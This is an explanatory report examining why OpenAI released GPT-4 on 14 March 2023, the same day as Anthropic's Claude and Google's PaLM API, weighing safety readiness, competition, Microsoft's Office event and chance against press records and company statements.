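# Why GPT-4 launched on 14 March 2023, the same day as Claude and Google's PaLM API

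## The releases of March 2023 and the question of what set the date

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting which words come next. The American company OpenAI released it on Tuesday 14 March 2023. On the same day Anthropic, a smaller rival, opened its chatbot Claude to more business customers, and Google announced the PaLM API, an interface through which outside developers could send requests to Google's PaLM model and build it into their own products. A week later Google began giving the public access to Bard, its competitor to OpenAI's ChatGPT.

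The trade press noticed the shared date at once. Voicebot, in *Anthropic Unveils Generative AI Chatbot Claude* (2023), wrote that Claude's arrival on GPT-4's launch day "may be a coincidence" but was notable. OpenAI may have chosen the date because it judged its safety work sufficient, because it feared rivals would get ahead, or because the day suited Microsoft's schedule. It may also have had no important reason. No public OpenAI document explains the choice of day, and no named insider has described how the company made it, so every explanation is inferred from indirect evidence.

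### The companies in early 2023

OpenAI was best known for ChatGPT, the free chatbot it had released on 30 November 2022, which had more than 100 million users by early February. Microsoft backed the company with money and hardware. The launch announcement, *GPT-4*, says that OpenAI had spent two years rebuilding its training software and had designed a supercomputer with Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft wanted to use OpenAI's models in its own products, especially the search engine Bing and the Office programs.

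Google had built large language models for years without offering the public a chatbot. Fortune's AI editor, Kahn (2023), wrote in *GPT-4 debuts and Google beats Microsoft in race to add generative A.I* that ChatGPT and the alliance behind it had caught the company flat-footed. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic in 2021, with Dario Amodei as chief executive. Google invested $300 million in Anthropic in February 2023, and the news site ForkLog reported another $300 million from Spark Capital in March, at a valuation of $4.1 billion.

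Google and Anthropic were partners as well as competitors, so the field was not quite a three-way race. Rappler's *Alphabet-backed Anthropic releases OpenAI competitor Claude* opened by presenting Anthropic, funded by Google's parent Alphabet, as a rival to Microsoft-backed OpenAI. Google also distributed Anthropic's models. Kahn noted that one of Google's announcements on 14 March was a cloud platform update that gave customers access to models from allied labs, including Anthropic. The date Google and Anthropic shared therefore needs less explanation than the date either shared with OpenAI.

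### From training to release

The first and largest stage of training a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large body of data. OpenAI pretrained GPT-4 on public data, much of it from the internet, and on data it had licensed. Most of the model's knowledge stops at September 2021. Pretraining produces a base model, which is capable but hard to steer, and its reply to a question may be far from what the user wanted.

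Post-training makes the model usable. People judge sample answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. For GPT-4, OpenAI added a reward signal for safety. A classifier, itself a version of GPT-4, labelled the model's replies to safety-related prompts, and OpenAI used those labels to reward refusals of harmful requests and discourage refusals of legitimate ones.

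At the same time, people red-team the model, which means trying to make it misbehave before release. OpenAI worked with more than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, and used their findings in further training. For instance, it collected extra data to make the model better at refusing requests for ways to synthesize dangerous chemicals. Each round can produce a new snapshot, a version of the model frozen on a given date for testing or release. The snapshot that developers could request at launch was named gpt-4-0314 after the launch date, and the name does not show when OpenAI froze it.

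OpenAI wrote that the model's capabilities seem to come mainly from pretraining, and that human feedback does not raise exam scores and can lower them. Much of what impressed people in March 2023 was therefore already there when pretraining ended. Post-training and red teaming, unlike pretraining, have no natural end. At launch, OpenAI called its results "far from perfect" and acknowledged that jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's rules, still worked. A model is therefore ready when somebody judges its remaining flaws acceptable, and outside pressure can shift that judgement without anyone noticing.

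### From ChatGPT to Bard

The word "launch" covers very different things in these months, from a stage presentation to a website that anyone could open.

| Date | Company | Event | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI | ChatGPT | Anyone, free of charge |
| 6 February 2023 | Google | Bard announced | Announcement, with a limited test among selected testers |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft | New Bing with a chatbot | Limited test, still in beta in mid-March |
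| 14 March 2023 | Google | PaLM API; AI features for Docs, Gmail and other Workspace tools | Announcement, with a limited test for selected developers and companies |
| 14 March 2023 | Anthropic | Claude | Limited release: organisations could request access |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | Any paying ChatGPT subscriber; waitlist for developers |
| 16 March 2023 | Microsoft | AI features for Office | Announcement |
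| 16 March 2023 | Baidu (Chinese search company) | AI announcement | Announcement |
| 21 March 2023 | Google | Bard opened | Limited release: public waitlist in the US and UK |

Google's release was the most limited of the three on 14 March. In Google's post for developers, *PaLM API & MakerSuite*, Huffman and Woodward (2023) promised a private preview for selected developers, with a waitlist to follow. Google's *PaLM API & MakerSuite moving into public preview* confirms that the preview stayed private until the company released its next model, PaLM 2. Anthropic was further along. Its *Introducing Claude* (2023) describes several months of closed testing with partners such as Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo, and some Quora users could already talk to Claude in Quora's chat app, Poe. From 14 March, other organisations could request access.

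Of the three, only GPT-4 was available to the public directly from its maker that day, through a paid ChatGPT Plus subscription. The release was still partial. OpenAI capped subscribers' usage, expected a severe shortage of computing capacity, admitted developers gradually and held back the model's ability to read images. Reuters' *ChatGPT maker starts release of powerful AI known as GPT-4* (2023) described the release as just beginning. Some people had already used a version of GPT-4 without knowing it through the new Bing, as Microsoft disclosed on 14 March. Two days later, Parisi's *OpenAI Announces Official Launch of GPT-4 Multimodal Tech* (2023) still described Bing's chatbot as in beta.

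The dates in the table make it harder to say which company was ahead. Google announced Bard five weeks before GPT-4 launched and opened it to users a week after. If OpenAI was hurrying to beat Bard, it could only have been trying to launch before Bard opened to users.

### The order of events on 14 March

None of the three companies' posts gives a time of day, so this report infers the order from the timestamps on press articles and from reporters' passing remarks. The times below are in US Eastern time.

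Google announced its news before OpenAI did. Kahn's newsletter, stamped 2:01 pm, is mainly about Google's news, which he called the big story of the day until OpenAI's announcement. He wrote that GPT-4 appeared just as the newsletter was going to press. He also quoted Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud business, from a press briefing Google had held.

Claude probably came before GPT-4 too, though by less. Bloomberg's *New ChatGPT Challenger Emerges With 'Claude'* (Metz, 2023) is stamped 9:00 am Pacific (noon Eastern). A time exactly on the hour would make sense if Anthropic had given reporters the news in advance under an embargo, but nothing confirms that it did. That afternoon, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI debuts GPT-4 as rival Anthropic rolls out new Claude chatbot* (2023) said Claude was introduced "shortly before" GPT-4. The Decoder's *Anthropic introduces Claude, an AI assistant trained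 by an AI* treated the two launches as simultaneous and described the timing as unfortunate for Anthropic, whose news got somewhat lost.

Another clue to GPT-4's release time is the blog entry that the programmer Willison (2023) posted about it at 5:02 pm, with no time zone given. If the blog uses universal time, that is 1:02 pm Eastern, which would fit Kahn's account well. Willison's entry on Claude shows 8:01 pm, but he added it in February 2026 to fill a gap in his records, so that time isn't evidence of when Claude was released. OpenAI's forum notice invited developers to a livestream at 1 pm "PST", which was hours after the Bloomberg story however the time zone is read.

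GPT-4 probably launched last, between about noon and 2 pm Eastern. No timestamp shows whether Google or Anthropic was first. That order rules out the simple account in which OpenAI announced before the other two. It is also hard to believe that OpenAI was reacting to them that day, because GPT-4 came with a 98-page technical report, a livestream and published prices, which take more than an hour or two to prepare. Google and Anthropic had not yet given prices for their models. Kurian acknowledged this for Google at his briefing, and Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches Claude, a Chatbot To Rival OpenAI's ChatGPT* carried a report that Anthropic's were still to come. This suggests, though only weakly, that OpenAI's launch was not the most hurried of the three.

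Google and Anthropic may have been reacting to OpenAI instead. They had some warning, since news that GPT-4 was coming had got out the week before, according to OnMSFT's *OpenAI head Sam Altman announces ChatGPT-4* (2023). A forum post from the time, *PaLM API and MakerSuite*, raised the possibility that Google had rushed out its API to compete with GPT-4, but offered no evidence. Kahn linked Google's haste to Microsoft's Office event that Thursday.

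### The season, the week and the day

"What set the date?" runs together three questions, and they may well have different answers.

One question is why GPT-4 came out in early 2023 and not in the autumn of 2022, or much later. The reference site LifeArchitect, on its page *GPT-4*, dates the end of training to August 2022 (this must mean pretraining, since post-training continued) and quotes OpenAI's paper as giving eight months to safety research, risk assessment and iteration before launch. OpenAI's announcement gives six months for aligning the model. By either figure, OpenAI had a very capable model throughout the autumn, but in November it released ChatGPT on the older GPT-3.5, a choice that insiders have since discussed in the press and under oath. Safety work could explain the most about the timing on a scale of months, because post-training and red teaming take that long.

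The choice of week is a separate question. Microsoft had its Office event on Thursday 16 March, Baidu also had an event planned, and Google was a week from opening Bard. Word of the GPT-4 launch was already circulating the week before, so OpenAI had presumably settled on a target by then, and anything that happened on 13 or 14 March is unlikely to have decided it.

The exact day, Tuesday 14 March, draws attention because of Claude and the PaLM API, but it is the part of the date with the least evidence to explain it. The reason may have been trivial. Pi Day falls on 14 March (3/14 in American notation), which might appeal to a publicity department, and a Tuesday launch leaves a clear day before a partner's event on Thursday.

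Evidence that answers one of these questions does not answer the others. Proof that red teaming ran into February would help explain why GPT-4 launched that season, but not why it launched on that Tuesday. Similarly, proof that Microsoft's event determined the week would not show that anyone cut the safety work short.

### The rival explanations

The readiness explanation is that OpenAI launched GPT-4 when it judged its safety and quality work sufficient. The main evidence is the long gap between pretraining and launch, and the improvement OpenAI measured over GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely to respond to requests for disallowed content, and it handled sensitive requests in line with company policy 29 per cent more often. These figures do not show what level OpenAI required for launch, or when GPT-4 reached it. Stronger evidence would be a criterion that OpenAI wrote down beforehand,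 with a dated test result showing that GPT-4 met it shortly before 14 March. Evidence that OpenAI postponed a planned launch because of a poor test result would be nearly as strong.

According to the competition explanation, GPT-4 launched when it did because OpenAI expected rivals to release first or catch up. The strongest form of this explanation is pre-emption, in which OpenAI launched earlier than it otherwise would have so that a rival would not launch first. Given the order of events that day, the realistic targets for pre-emption are Baidu's announcement on the 16th and Bard's opening on the 21st. In a looser form, OpenAI knew no rival's date but felt that competitors were catching up, which could explain the season of the launch but hardly the exact day. Messages showing that OpenAI learned of a rival's plans and then moved its own date would strongly support pre-emption, as would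 a record of tests it dropped or shortened to meet the date. Press coverage describing a race is weaker evidence, since reporters would have written it whatever OpenAI's reasons were.

Two other possible explanations don't involve rivalry between OpenAI and the other companies. The first is that OpenAI timed the launch to suit its partner Microsoft, which was about to present AI features for Office. Presenting them would have been awkward while the model behind them was officially unannounced. Joint launch plans or invitations from before the leak would support this explanation, particularly if OpenAI's date moved along with Microsoft's. The second is chance, which could explain why the three companies' dates matched but not why OpenAI chose its own. Companies were releasing AI products every few days that spring, so some overlap was to be expected. Chance would be the natural explanation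 if evidence showed that each company had fixed its date well in advance, without knowing the others' plans.

Readiness and competition are hard to separate because both can be true. A company can finish a serious testing programme and still have let its rivals influence how much testing it considered enough. Two counterfactual questions distinguish the explanations better than any motive OpenAI might claim. Would GPT-4 still have come out in March if Google and Anthropic had shown no sign of releasing anything that spring? Would OpenAI have postponed the launch if the red team had found something alarming in the first week of March? If the answer to both is yes, readiness set the date. If it is no to both, the competition explanation becomes much more plausible, although a commitment to Microsoft could have fixed the date just as firmly.

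## What Google's and Anthropic's own records show

A rival's plans could have affected GPT-4's launch date only if OpenAI could see them. Google and Anthropic discussed their plans in early 2023 in launch posts, an essay on strategy and remarks to reporters, and a good deal of Google's internal debate about its plans also leaked.

### Google's announcement of 14 March

In *The next generation of AI for developers and Google Workspace*, Kurian (2023), the head of Google's cloud business, announced products at very different stages of completion. They included the PaLM API and MakerSuite, a tool for trying out prompts before writing any code. Google also added text and image models to Vertex AI, its platform for cloud customers to build and run machine learning systems, and introduced Generative AI App Builder, which businesses could use to make chatbots and search tools. It promised that Gmail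 and Google Docs would write a first draft from a topic the user typed in.

| Product | Who could use it on 14 March | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM API | Selected developers, in a private preview | Waitlist, other model sizes, prices |
| MakerSuite | The same developers | Model tuning, synthetic data, prompt engineering features |
| Vertex AI additions | "Trusted testers" | Audio and video models, prices |
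| Generative AI App Builder | "Trusted testers" | Wider release, prices |
| Drafting in Gmail and Docs | Nobody yet: testers would get it "in the coming weeks" | Features for Slides, Sheets, Meet and Chat |

Google's posts differ slightly on how much was available. Kurian wrote that selected developers could use the API and MakerSuite that day. A little later, Huffman and Woodward wrote on the developers' blog that Google "will be" making the tools available, and they also used the future tense for most of what they promised for MakerSuite. The only model offered was an "efficient" one, which in practice meant a smaller one.

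Kahn named some of the trusted testers, including Toyota, Deutsche Bank and the Mayo Clinic. Companies of that size rarely sign up for such a test in a few days, so Google had probably been preparing the programme for weeks. But Google could announce a private preview on almost any day, because so little had to be finished first. Its choice of day is therefore better evidence of its motives than of its readiness.

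### Whether Google was aiming at Microsoft or at GPT-4

Kahn inferred from the lack of prices that Google was hurrying to get in before Microsoft's Thursday event. The lack of prices is weak evidence on its own. Kurian told reporters that Google had never before sold access to its new general models through an API. It had either given its AI work away as open-source software or built it into its own products. A company selling something for the first time may well try it with a few testers before setting a price. Kahn's reading is plausible, and he was at the briefing or close to it, but he quoted nobody at Google confirming it.

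Google's products partly support Kahn's view. AI drafting in Docs and Gmail competes directly with AI drafting in Word and Outlook, which Microsoft was about to present. The PaLM API fits that view less well, because a developer choosing a language model in March 2023 would have compared PaLM with OpenAI's models. This gives some support to the speculation in the forum post *PaLM API and MakerSuite* that GPT-4 was the target.

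Google may not have had to distinguish between Microsoft's event and GPT-4. MediaPost's *Google Unveils Generative AI Capabilities In Gmail, Docs* reports that Andreas Braun, the chief technology officer of Microsoft Germany, had said the week before that Thursday's event would probably include the release of GPT-4. Anyone at Google who believed this would have expected a Tuesday announcement to come before both GPT-4 and the new Office features. MediaPost's headline described Google's news as coming "ahead of" the reported GPT-4 release. Microsoft is still the better explanation for Google's timing, because competing with it is the only motive given in the reporting, but GPT-4 could easily have been part of what worried Google about Microsoft.

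On this account, Google chose Tuesday to get its news out before Microsoft's event on Thursday. It probably did not expect GPT-4 to launch on the 14th, since announcing a few hours earlier would have gained it little. That would explain Google's timing without any contact with OpenAI, but not OpenAI's timing, unless OpenAI also had a reason to announce before Microsoft's event.

### From the "code red" to Bard

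By March 2023, Google had been publicly and privately alarmed about ChatGPT for three months. In December 2022, newspapers reported that the company's management had declared a "code red" because it saw ChatGPT as a threat to its search business. According to many of the reports, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, issued the alert himself, but he later denied this to the New York Times.

Google had shown LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in 2021 but had not released it to the public. At a company meeting, employees asked whether that had been a missed opportunity. Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, replied that LaMDA could do much the same things as ChatGPT, but that releasing a system that might spread false information carried risks. By January 2023, managers were telling staff to speed up work on a competitor to ChatGPT, and employees were testing a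 chatbot called Apprentice Bard.

Google announced Bard on 6 February, the day before Microsoft presented its new Bing, and several news outlets described the announcement as a rushed attempt to beat Microsoft. Pichai denied that it was a knee-jerk reaction. About 10,000 trusted testers received access, and Google reportedly planned a wider release for the end of the month. On 8 February, Google showed Bard at an event in Paris that went badly. Viewers noticed that a Bard demonstration contained a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value.

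After that Google appeared to slow down. Pichai asked some 80,000 employees to spend two to four hours each testing Bard, and another executive, Prabhakar Raghavan, asked them to correct the wrong answers they found. Some testers told their superiors that Google should not release it. Google's AI ethics staff produced a negative risk assessment, which executives reportedly overruled. When Google opened Bard's waitlist on 21 March, the chatbot still ran on LaMDA, although Google had a more powerful model, PaLM. Ten days later Pichai said that Bard would move to PaLM.

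The internal records that have become public show a release made under competitive pressure. They include an alert naming the rival product, instructions to hurry, and a risk assessment that managers set aside.

It is unclear whether Bard's opening on 21 March influenced OpenAI's choice of date. Google does not seem to have announced the day in advance, though the public had known since 6 February that Bard would open fairly soon. OpenAI might also have heard how good or poor Bard was, because so many employees and testers were using it. Far fewer people would have known the opening date, and no report says that OpenAI learned it.

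Google reportedly planned to release Bard by the end of February. If OpenAI was determined to launch GPT-4 before the public could use Bard, it should have felt the most pressure that month, when Bard appeared to be a few weeks away. Yet OpenAI did not officially announce GPT-4 in February. This is far from decisive, since OpenAI may not have been able to launch any sooner. Still, the Paris event had given OpenAI less to fear from Bard, and by 14 March Bard was two weeks overdue with no public sign that anything had changed. Bard could have contributed to a general feeling at OpenAI that spring was the time to launch, but it is a poor explanation for why GPT-4 launched that particular week.

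OpenAI is at least as likely to have influenced Google's timing as the reverse. Google was already testing its chatbot, Bard, when OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model. A week later, Google opened Bard through a waitlist, using its older technology. No published Google document links the two events, and Google could have had the waitlist and its disclaimer about inaccurate answers ready for some time.

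### Why Anthropic held Claude back

In its essay *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had decided to use it for safety research rather than release it publicly. That training took place some months before GPT-4's pretraining reportedly ended in August, and at least half a year before ChatGPT was released.

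Anthropic believed that some safety problems appear only in large, capable models and that some safety methods work only on them, so it reasoned that it had to build such models to study them. Building them could speed up the deployment of risky technology across the industry, so Anthropic generally did not publish its work on making models more capable and tried to be careful about demonstrating what its best models could do. It was equally worried that excessive caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the leading ones.

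The essay also said that Anthropic had begun deploying Claude once "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had become smaller. This condition did not require Claude to achieve any test result, and Anthropic could meet it by waiting for another company to release a better model. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 closed much of the gap.

Anthropic was waiting for others to catch up before it released Claude, so the timing of the release depended on OpenAI by design. If OpenAI's leaders had known of this policy and believed it, they would have had little reason to fear that Anthropic would release a more capable model first. But Anthropic published its explanation only six days before GPT-4 launched, when OpenAI had very probably settled on at least a target week. Over the winter, OpenAI had to base its view of Anthropic on rumour, private contacts and the products that were already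 using Claude.

Anthropic had run a closed test of Claude since late 2022, and *Anthropic Unveils Generative AI Chatbot Claude* listed several products that already ran on it in whole or in part before the official launch. They included Notion's writing assistant, which had opened to the public in February, and DuckAssist, a feature of the search engine DuckDuckGo that answers questions using Wikipedia. Juni Learning, an online education company, had built a tutoring bot on Claude, and Robin AI was using it to suggest new wording for contracts.

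### Claude's launch and Google's stake in Anthropic

On 14 March Anthropic offered two versions, Claude and the cheaper, faster Claude Instant, through a chat page and an API. It explained that months of work with partners had let it test the system carefully and that it was now ready to offer Claude more widely. A spokesperson told TechCrunch in an email, relayed by Slashdot, that Anthropic had been investing for several months in infrastructure to serve its models and was confident it could meet demand.

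Both statements explain why Claude came out that season, but not why it came out on 14 March. Anthropic does not appear to have given a reason for the date since. The launch post does not mention GPT-4.

It is hard to tell from Anthropic's behaviour whether it knew that OpenAI would launch GPT-4 that day. The Decoder thought the timing was unfortunate, and if Anthropic had known, it might have waited a week. But it might also have chosen to launch just before GPT-4, because that would give a small company a place in the day's biggest technology story. SiliconANGLE, for instance, put both products in one headline and compared them point by point.

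Google's $300 million investment in Anthropic also raises the suspicion that the two companies planned their announcements together. Kahn listed Anthropic, Cohere, AI21 Labs and Midjourney as the partner labs in Google's cloud news. Companies normally ask before naming a partner in an announcement, so somebody at Anthropic probably knew that Google had cloud news coming.

That falls well short of a joint launch. Anthropic was one of four labs on the list. Kurian promised new partnerships in general terms in his post but did not name Anthropic or Claude. Anthropic's launch post did not mention Google, and Kahn's long account of Google's news does not mention Claude's release. Two companies coordinating for publicity would surely have mentioned each other. They might have quietly agreed to share a date, but it is hard to see what either would have gained, and Google's apparent reason for choosing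 Tuesday had nothing to do with Anthropic.

Google's investment does not explain the start of Claude's deployment either, if a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum remembered correctly. In the discussion *Anthropic Core Views on AI Safety*, the commenter recalled that Claude's first limited public deployment came about a month before the investment and about two months after the bankruptcy of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had been Anthropic's biggest funder. Anthropic may therefore have had a commercial motive, since a company that has lost its main backer has good reason to show investors a product, but it has not given this as a reason.

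### The delay as a costly signal

The best-known interpretation of Claude's delay came from *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 paper by Helen Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board, and her co-authors. They wrote it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, where Toner worked. *Decoding Intentions* examines how governments and companies can make others believe what they say about their intentions in AI.

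Their answer was the costly signal, a statement or action for which the sender will pay a price if it fails to follow through. The price can be political, reputational or financial. They distinguished four mechanisms by the way the sender pays:

- With tied hands, the sender makes a public commitment and suffers if it breaks it.
- Sunk costs are priced in from the start, as with a large investment in testing facilities.
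- Installment costs fall due in the future, for instance through continued verification of a system.
- Reducible costs are paid up front, but the sender can win them back over time through what it does later.

Toner and her co-authors classed Claude's delay as an installment cost. They argued that Anthropic gave up possible revenue it could not recover by holding the model back until another company had released something similarly capable, and that this made its commitment to safety more believable. The delay, they argued, showed that Anthropic was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off elsewhere. Their example was Google, which had created a "green lane" to get AI products through internal review faster.

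They contrasted this with GPT-4's system card, OpenAI's published account of the model's risks, tests and safeguards. Researchers thought well of the card, but Toner and her co-authors considered it less successful as a message about OpenAI's priorities, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. The comparison is about how the companies' actions looked from outside. Although Toner sat on OpenAI's board, neither she nor her co-authors claimed inside knowledge of how OpenAI had chosen GPT-4's date, so the paper is not evidence on that point.

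Nobody can see the intention behind a delay, which weakens the argument. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), which appeared some months before the CSET paper, illustrated the general problem with poisonous frogs. Their bright colours warn off predators, and harmless frogs that copy the colours get the same protection while making the warning less reliable for everyone. Making a signal hard to send can keep it honest, but only if it is harder to send for those who are faking. In 2022, a careful company would have kept its chatbot private, but so would a company that lacked the servers to run it for customers. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had spent months building that capacity.

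How much Anthropic gave up by delaying Claude is also uncertain. Claude could have earned it a lot of attention and money in the autumn of 2022, but this became obvious only after ChatGPT's success, which surprised most of the industry. When Anthropic decided in the spring to wait, it may have thought it was giving up little. For the delay to work as a signal, others also had to know about it, and Anthropic didn't fully explain it in public until it was nearly over. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* allows for some of this by noting that not all signals are intentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments.

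Readers of Anthropic's essay had been arguing about this since March. On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, one commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* thought Anthropic deserved a fair bit of credit for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT, because start-ups normally rush to market and Anthropic had passed up investment and publicity. Another replied that OpenAI employees had learned what Claude could do anyway, so it was unclear that holding it back had prevented any racing. The first commenter responded by ranking four choices from best to worst by how much they speed up AI development: building nothing, building a model in complete secrecy, building one that competitors find out about, and releasing one to customers with heavy publicity.

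That exchange matters more for GPT-4's date than how much credit Anthropic deserves. If OpenAI had heard about Claude before its release, Anthropic's restraint would have done little to relieve the pressure on OpenAI and could even have added to it, because OpenAI would have known that a capable rival product existed but not when it would appear. However, the claim about the leak came from a forum comment, and the commenter gave only about a 30 per cent chance to the further guess that ChatGPT owed a good deal to somebody at OpenAI having seen or heard about Claude.

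Other critics doubted that the restraint was worth much even if it was sincere. One LessWrong participant took the phrase about the smaller gap to mean that Claude was still somewhat ahead of anything public when Anthropic began deploying it, and worried that OpenAI and Anthropic were speeding each other up. On the Effective Altruism Forum, someone asked what purpose deploying Claude served other than feeding an arms race. A later critique, summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, accused Anthropic's leaders of having given investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models, and of dropping this without acknowledgement by the time of Claude 3 Opus. Some employees have reportedly denied that it was ever a commitment. If it was, Anthropic stopped keeping it, though this is poor evidence about what it intended in the spring of 2022.

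The paper became famous in November 2023, during the dispute in which OpenAI's board briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. News reports said he had objected to Toner's comparison of the two companies. The writer Gwern, in a comment reposted by Willison (2023), thought the paper was a pretext for getting Toner off the board. Either way, the quarrel was about how the launches looked seven months after they happened.

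### What OpenAI could have known

OpenAI must have known by early March 2023 that Claude was in commercial use. Kahn's newsletter reported that DuckDuckGo had built DuckAssist with technology from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so at least one OpenAI customer was openly using Anthropic's model too. OpenAI could also read Anthropic's essay of 8 March, and it had known since February that Bard was coming. All of this was public, and it could have made OpenAI feel that its lead was shrinking.

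Shared customers or reporters with advance notice might have told OpenAI that Anthropic would release Claude on 14 March or that Google would open Bard on 21 March, but there is no evidence that any of them did. Google's and Anthropic's records can show why those companies acted when they did, but not what OpenAI believed about their plans. Even a mistaken belief could have changed OpenAI's launch date. OpenAI might have hurried to beat a Bard release that Google had already postponed, or it might have known the hour of Claude's launch and ignored it.

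## What Microsoft's statements and plans show about the launch week

Microsoft, unlike Google and Anthropic, had inside knowledge of OpenAI's plans. It hosted OpenAI's models, had been using GPT-4 in Bing since February, and was preparing an event that depended on the models. What its staff said and scheduled before the launch is therefore some of the best outside evidence of when OpenAI settled on a date.

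### Andreas Braun's remark on 9 March

The launch week first became public on Thursday 9 March, at a Microsoft Germany presentation called "AI in Focus - Digital Kickoff". Four employees spoke in German to business customers, mostly about what companies could do with language models on Azure. One of them, chief technology officer Braun, said, "We will introduce GPT-4 next week". He also promised multimodal models, which handle more than text, and gave video as an example.

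The German technology site Heise had a reporter there, and its article *GPT-4 is coming next week* (Hahn, 2023) described the remark as rather casual. The event was not a press conference, and the speakers took no audience questions in the final panel, so nobody there could ask Braun what he meant.

Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI confirmed or denied Hahn's story. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 reveal*, a Microsoft Germany spokesperson declined to comment but pointed to an event on 16 March at which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, would talk about AI at work. OpenAI told Futurism on 10 March that it "has not announced any timing for GPT-4", which was true but left open whether a launch was near. Futurism also reported that Hahn had defended her story on Twitter and claimed that someone from Microsoft had thanked her for it. A slip at a sales event is a simpler explanation than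 a deliberate leak by Microsoft, which is possible but supported here only by thanks from an unnamed person.

Braun was right about the launch week but only partly right about what GPT-4 could do. The model could interpret images but answered only in text, and Hahn noted in *OpenAI presents GPT-4* (2023) that OpenAI had not mentioned producing video. Before the launch, The Decoder had suggested that Braun might have meant video as an input, but OpenAI did not announce that either.

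Braun may have been thinking of multimodal AI in general. His colleague Holger Kenn explained at the same event how such systems can turn text into images, music and video, and Microsoft had released its own multimodal model, Kosmos-1, at the start of the month. Someone who had seen OpenAI's launch material would have been unlikely to use video as the example, so Braun had probably learned the timing second-hand, without much detail about the model.

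### What the remark implies about the date

Braun more likely knew something about the timing than guessed it, because an executive who was guessing would have had good reason to hedge in front of customers, and he did not. He could still have been guessing. Rumours already had GPT-4 arriving in the first quarter, and only three full working weeks of the quarter remained, so somebody who trusted the rumours had roughly a one in three chance of naming the right week.

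If he did, the news had reached a national subsidiary by 9 March, five days before Google's and Anthropic's announcements. OpenAI therefore cannot have chosen the week in response to those announcements, although it could have changed the day within it.

Pre-emption is harder to exclude, because OpenAI or Microsoft could have learned of a rival's plans privately in February or early March and picked the week accordingly. A month earlier, Microsoft had apparently brought another launch forward by two or three weeks with Google in mind. OnMSFT's *Microsoft's year of AI continues with tentative March announcements* (2023) relayed a report by The Verge, based on unnamed sources, that Microsoft had planned to launch the new Bing in late February but moved it up to 7 February as Google was preparing its own announcements. No comparable report exists about GPT-4's date.

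Braun's "we" also leaves some doubt about whose plan he was describing. He worked for Microsoft and may have known only that it intended to present products built on GPT-4 the following Thursday. If so, his remark is evidence that Microsoft expected to name the model publicly by 16 March, but not that OpenAI had set its own launch day.

Even under that weaker interpretation, Microsoft's event would have been a deadline for OpenAI, unless Microsoft was willing to leave the model's name out of its presentation, as it had done with Bing.

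### Why many people expected a launch on Thursday

Microsoft had been planning its Office event for at least a month. On 10 February, OnMSFT reported that a presentation of AI features for Word, Outlook and other Office programs was tentatively scheduled for March. Early in March, Microsoft announced that Nadella and Jared Spataro, the head of Microsoft 365 (the subscription that includes the Office programs), would host "The Future of Work with AI" at 11 am Eastern on Thursday 16 March. Engadget covered the announcement in *Microsoft is holding a 'future of work' AI event on March 16th*.

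People who heard about Braun's remark could easily connect it to Microsoft's large AI event. He had said that "we" would introduce GPT-4, the event was in the week he named, and Microsoft's spokesperson had mentioned it when asked about GPT-4. The Decoder wrote that the event would be a fitting occasion, but cautioned that GPT-4 was still OpenAI's product.

Other outlets then repeated the guess as if Braun had said it. Voicebot's *OpenAI Hints at Upcoming GPT-4 Large Language Model Release Date* said that Braun had hinted to Heise that GPT-4 would officially debut at the event on 16 March. But in Hahn's article, Braun named a week and did not mention the event. MediaPost reported on 14 March that Braun had connected GPT-4 with Thursday's event, probably relying on retellings like Voicebot's. Google's staff could have read the same articles, so the mistake may have influenced what Google expected,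 but it is not evidence of what OpenAI planned.

Before the launch, some writers doubted that GPT-4 would be released at Microsoft's Thursday event. In *Are you ready for the AI-powered work revolution by Microsoft?*, Demirkol expected GPT-4 soon but thought the event would be about Microsoft 365.

Demirkol was right. Microsoft used the event to introduce Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that drafts documents, summarises email threads and analyses spreadsheets. In its written announcement, Microsoft (2023) mentioned GPT-4 once, as one of the models behind the product, and stressed that Copilot was more than ChatGPT inside Office. Only a small group of customers was testing it, and Microsoft said it would announce prices later. The company wanted attention for its own software, and announcing a new OpenAI model at the same event would have drawn some of that attention away.

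*Microsoft Launches Copilot* (Wright, 2023) described the Thursday event as prerecorded. If the recording had originally unveiled GPT-4, Microsoft would have struggled to rework it between Tuesday and Thursday. So if the companies ever planned to launch GPT-4 on the Thursday, they probably dropped the idea well before 14 March.

### Why OpenAI may have chosen Tuesday

There may never have been a plan to launch on Thursday, since that expectation came from the press and a spokesperson's ambiguous answer. OpenAI was used to launching its own products, and had released ChatGPT itself so quickly that Microsoft employees were reportedly surprised. In February, Altman said in *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman*, published by the technology newsletter Stratechery, that Microsoft was "extremely understanding" when OpenAI needed to sell something on its own. He was speaking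 about the partnership in general, so it is an inference that he and Microsoft treated GPT-4 this way.

OpenAI may also have launched first so that Microsoft could follow. Sources show that the companies coordinated. GeekWire spotted two Microsoft executives, cloud chief Scott Guthrie and chief technology officer Kevin Scott, in OpenAI's launch video. Within minutes of OpenAI's announcement, Microsoft confirmed that Bing was using GPT-4, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Has Been Using OpenAI's New GPT-4 For Five-Weeks* (2023). Microsoft must have known the launch day in advance, and very likely the hour.

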